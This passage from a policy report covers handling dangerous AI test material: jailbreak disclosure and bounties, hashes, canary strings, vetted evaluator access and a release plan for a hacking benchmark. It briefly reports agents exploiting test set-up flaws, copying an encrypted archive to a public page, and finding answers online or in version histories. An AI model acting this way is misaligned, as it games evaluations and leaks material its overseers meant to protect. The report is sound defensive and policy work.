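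### Delay and confidential reporting

Delaying disclosure is useful when somebody will fix the problem in the meantime. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. Outside researchers would report flaws on a standard form, and developers would run programmes to receive the reports. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, including other developers, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on theirs.

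The proposal also includes a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Without one, a person who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of the developer's terms of service. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a similar promise that also includes a commitment not to close researchers' accounts. The proposal would help most with closed models, since developers can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

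Some developers pay for confidential reports of jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made ChatGPT agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. Participants had to apply and to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings secret. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

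There is good evidence that prizes attract people who can find flaws. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to test a new set of safeguards, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through every level, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Whether prizes keep jailbreaks away from criminals is less clear, because nobody knows what the winners would have done otherwise. The prize money is at least competitive, since the forum seller who offered less restricted accounts for up to $600 would have needed 42 buyers at the top price to make $25,000.

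Secrecy terms can hinder fixes. If they cover every finding, a researcher may be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. They can also leave the researcher with no way to pressure a developer who does not act on a report. Terms that expire after a fixed period, or that allow reports to a government institute, would avoid most of these problems.

### Vetted access and public hashes

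Some material is too dangerous to publish but still needs outside scrutiny. MLCommons reserves the full record of its tests, including the attacks, answers and scores, for authorised auditors and researchers. One member organisation has already reviewed how the attacks were implemented. SecureBio shares its virology questions in a similar way.

Each additional recipient can leak the material, as the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike showed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

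1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

and with 50 it is about 39%. A team can reduce the risk by letting reviewers run the test on its own servers instead of sending them the files. They can then check the results without being able to copy everything in one go.

A team can also prove that it has a file without showing it to anyone. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its string, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. When the team releases the file, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. Anthropic published such hashes in April 2026 for flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found and that vendors had not yet fixed.

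Short files need an extra precaution. An answer key to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions. Someone who knew the format could hash all of them on a laptop within seconds and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

A published hash shows that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that an exploit works or that a test result is correct. Someone independent still has to examine the material to establish that. A dishonest team could also publish hashes of several contradictory findings and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

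### Storage and deletion

Material that never needs to leave one place is the easiest to protect from theft. A team can keep an answer key on computers with no connection to the internet or the office network, encrypt it, and store the decryption key elsewhere. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights, and the same rule could protect an answer key. Encryption protected the CyberGym archive that OpenAI's agents copied to a public page, but it doesn't help once an authorised user has opened the file on a compromised machine.

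NIST, NSA and CISA recommend several further controls for tests of agents. Testers should build new machines for each test where possible, so that no agent finds keys left behind by an earlier one. Agents should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. The agencies also tell testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, which is sensible after the summer of 2026. These practices are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

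Deleting material on a fixed date limits how long a thief has to take it. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the chance over ten years is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

so deleting the file after one year avoids most of the risk. But an auditor can't check a file that no longer exists, which is why MLCommons keeps its evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete whatever is most dangerous and least necessary for checking, such as a retrained model's weights and any spare copies of the answer key, and to keep one encrypted record of the rest.

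No one publishes figures on how often test material gets stolen, so there is no good way to compare these measures.

### Vetting, confidentiality and divided work

The EU code commits signatories to background checks on people who could get access to the weights of unreleased models. These checks can exclude someone with a known history, but they are poor at predicting what a person will do later. Peter Williams, for example, had worked for an intelligence agency before he stole Trenchant's exploits.

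Confidentiality agreements protect files and specific facts better than skill. An employer can show that a former employee copied a collection of jailbreaks, but can hardly forbid someone to remember how to set up a scaffold. Agreements can also silence people who have found something dangerous. California's law limits this by protecting employees who assess serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

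A team can also divide the work so that nobody sees the whole test. If 30 people each write ten questions of a 300-question test, anyone who leaves knows about 3% of it. Which questions each person sees may matter more than how many, because someone who knows one step of a hazardous procedure may be unable to carry out the rest.

Dividing the work of writing a test lowers its quality, since the people who write each part can't check whether the whole makes sense. At least one or two reviewers need to see the complete test, so they should get the closest vetting. No study seems to have compared leaks from teams that divide the work with leaks from teams that don't.

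### Keeping tests out of training data

A canary string is a long random code that a team puts in every file of a test. Developers who search their training data for the code can remove any file that contains it, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks them to do so. Anyone can also check whether a model has seen the code. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes comparing the probability that the model assigns to the real code with those it assigns to random codes of the same length. If the real code gets a higher probability than 999 random ones, the odds of that happening by chance are one in a thousand.

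Canary strings are better at detecting accidental training on a test than at preventing it. BIG-bench, a large public test, carried the best-known canary, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the test had got into GPT-4's training data. Someone who wants to train on a test can delete the canary. It is also lost when people discuss the questions elsewhere without copying it. Checking whether a model knows the canary can also give false alarms, because the model may have learned it from an article about canary strings.

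Keeping the questions private works better. MLCommons splits the prompts in its ordinary safety test, more than 24,000 per language, into a public practice set and a private official set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that began in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers can't see. The programme covers quantum science, genomics and public-safety video rather than dangerous abilities, but the same arrangement could work for testing those.

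*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) gives some idea of how much exposure to test questions can inflate a model's scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale wrote new questions to match a popular public maths test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. A leaked hacking test might teach a model more or less than a leaked maths test.

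Test questions can be exposed during the test itself, because when outsiders test a closed model, their questions pass through the developer's computers. Signatories of the EU code agree not to store or analyse these test runs without the evaluators' permission. That protects the questions, but it also means the developer's usual monitoring may not detect a malicious user who gains access to an evaluator's account. Models can also look up answers during a test. NIST found that some had used the internet to find walkthroughs of hacking challenges, so publishing an answer key can spoil a test even for models that never trained on it.

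### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a result without knowing how the testers got it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta published only one sentence about its tests for weapons risks, stating that it had found no meaningful uplift for malicious users. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

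What a developer can safely do with a model depends partly on whether it lacks dangerous abilities or has them but refuses to use them. If it reliably refuses, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled interface, but releasing its weights would let anyone remove the refusals. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to report results both with and without safeguards, and to give sensitive details to approved government bodies. OpenAI had already published both kinds of result for its o1 model. Developers can publish such scores without publishing any of the dangerous questions.

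STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, takes a similar approach. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. Developers would explain what a test measures, how they elicited the model's abilities, how well people did on the test and how the results affected their decisions. STREAM comes with a three-page template, which makes omissions easier to spot. But the standard is voluntary, and developers fill in the template themselves.

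Some mistakes go unnoticed unless outsiders can see the raw records. For example, models taking SWE-bench, a test of software repair, found answers in the projects' version histories. NIST notes that outsiders could work out how much this affected the scores because the transcripts were public. It suggests that testers who can't publish everything release a representative sample and keep the rest private. This works well for ordinary programming, but in hacking or biology the most informative transcripts may also be the most dangerous.

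Secrecy also concentrates expertise. A newcomer who can't see earlier tests will find it hard to build a better one, so developers keep returning to the same few firms. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, is the firm whose test environments caused trouble for several developers in 2026. CSIS recommends that Congress pay for independent evaluators' access, and that developers disclose enough about their methods for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse.

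### Outside assessors with inside access

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to answer some of these objections by letting assessors see more than the public can. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the new arrangements go further.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

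OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements make results much easier to check. An assessor who has seen the full records can report a misleading company summary without publishing the records. The arrangements help people outside the chosen firms much less. A university researcher still can't examine the evidence, and two of OpenAI's four assessors were already on its 2025 list. METR now works inside both companies, so its staff will learn about weaknesses at each, which makes it more important to vet them and secure their files.

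The redaction rights seem reasonable in principle, because a report could otherwise reveal a working attack or an unfixed flaw. They become a problem if a company uses them to hide embarrassing findings. Bank examiners answer to a regulator, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. The California rule would be a useful addition. If assessors always said when a company had removed something, what kind of information it was and whether they agreed with the removal, readers could judge how narrow the redactions were.

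The EU code gives outside testing a somewhat firmer basis. Signatories still choose the evaluators, but they agree to use qualified independent ones unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

### Deciding what to release from a hacking test

Suppose a research group has built a test of 100 hacking challenges based on real software, with an answer key of working exploits and a scaffold for running models. While writing the challenges, it found three flaws that nobody had reported. The group could divide the material like this:

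| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Methods, costs and overall scores with margins of error | Publish |
| Ten challenges with old, widely patched flaws, plus solutions | Publish with a canary string |
| The other 90 challenges and their scoring software | Share with vetted evaluators on the group's own servers |
| Answer key to those 90 | Withhold, and publish a hash |
| The three new flaws | Report privately, and publish after a fix |
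| Transcripts | Publish those for the ten samples, and let reviewers see the rest |
| Scaffold | Decide after measuring what it adds |

The ten samples let readers judge whether the challenges are realistic and the marking is fair. The group should assume that models will train on these samples, and should leave them out of later scores. It should hold back the scoring software for the other 90 challenges because automatic scoring turns a hacking test into a training environment.

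The answer key would probably help attackers most, because models did better in *CyberDualEval*'s experiment when they had working code. Defenders gain little from exploits for flaws that already have patches, since they can install the patches without seeing an exploit. Two outside reviewers should still test the key, because a hash can't show that the exploits work. Any challenge based on one of the three new flaws stays out of the shared set until the vendor has released a fix and users have had time to install it.

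To decide whether to publish its scaffold, the group runs the best open-weight model twice, once with an ordinary general-purpose agent and once with the scaffold. If the model solves 40 challenges with the ordinary agent and 42 with the scaffold, the difference could easily be chance, and publishing the scaffold would probably give attackers very little. If it solves 65 with the scaffold, the group should share the code only with vetted evaluators and publish only a general description of the design. It should also compare costs, since a scaffold that solves the same challenges for a tenth of the price could still help an attacker a lot.

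There is no agreed threshold for how large a gain is too large. The group should choose one before it sees the results, because researchers who have spent a year on a tool will be tempted to decide it is harmless. The group can also remove features the test doesn't need, such as a console for controlling several break-ins at once.

The group could repeat the comparison every six months with newer models. If ordinary agents have caught up, it can release the scaffold, having lost some time. A group that publishes too early cannot undo the release, as ThreatBook found when it tried to withdraw CyberStrikeAI.
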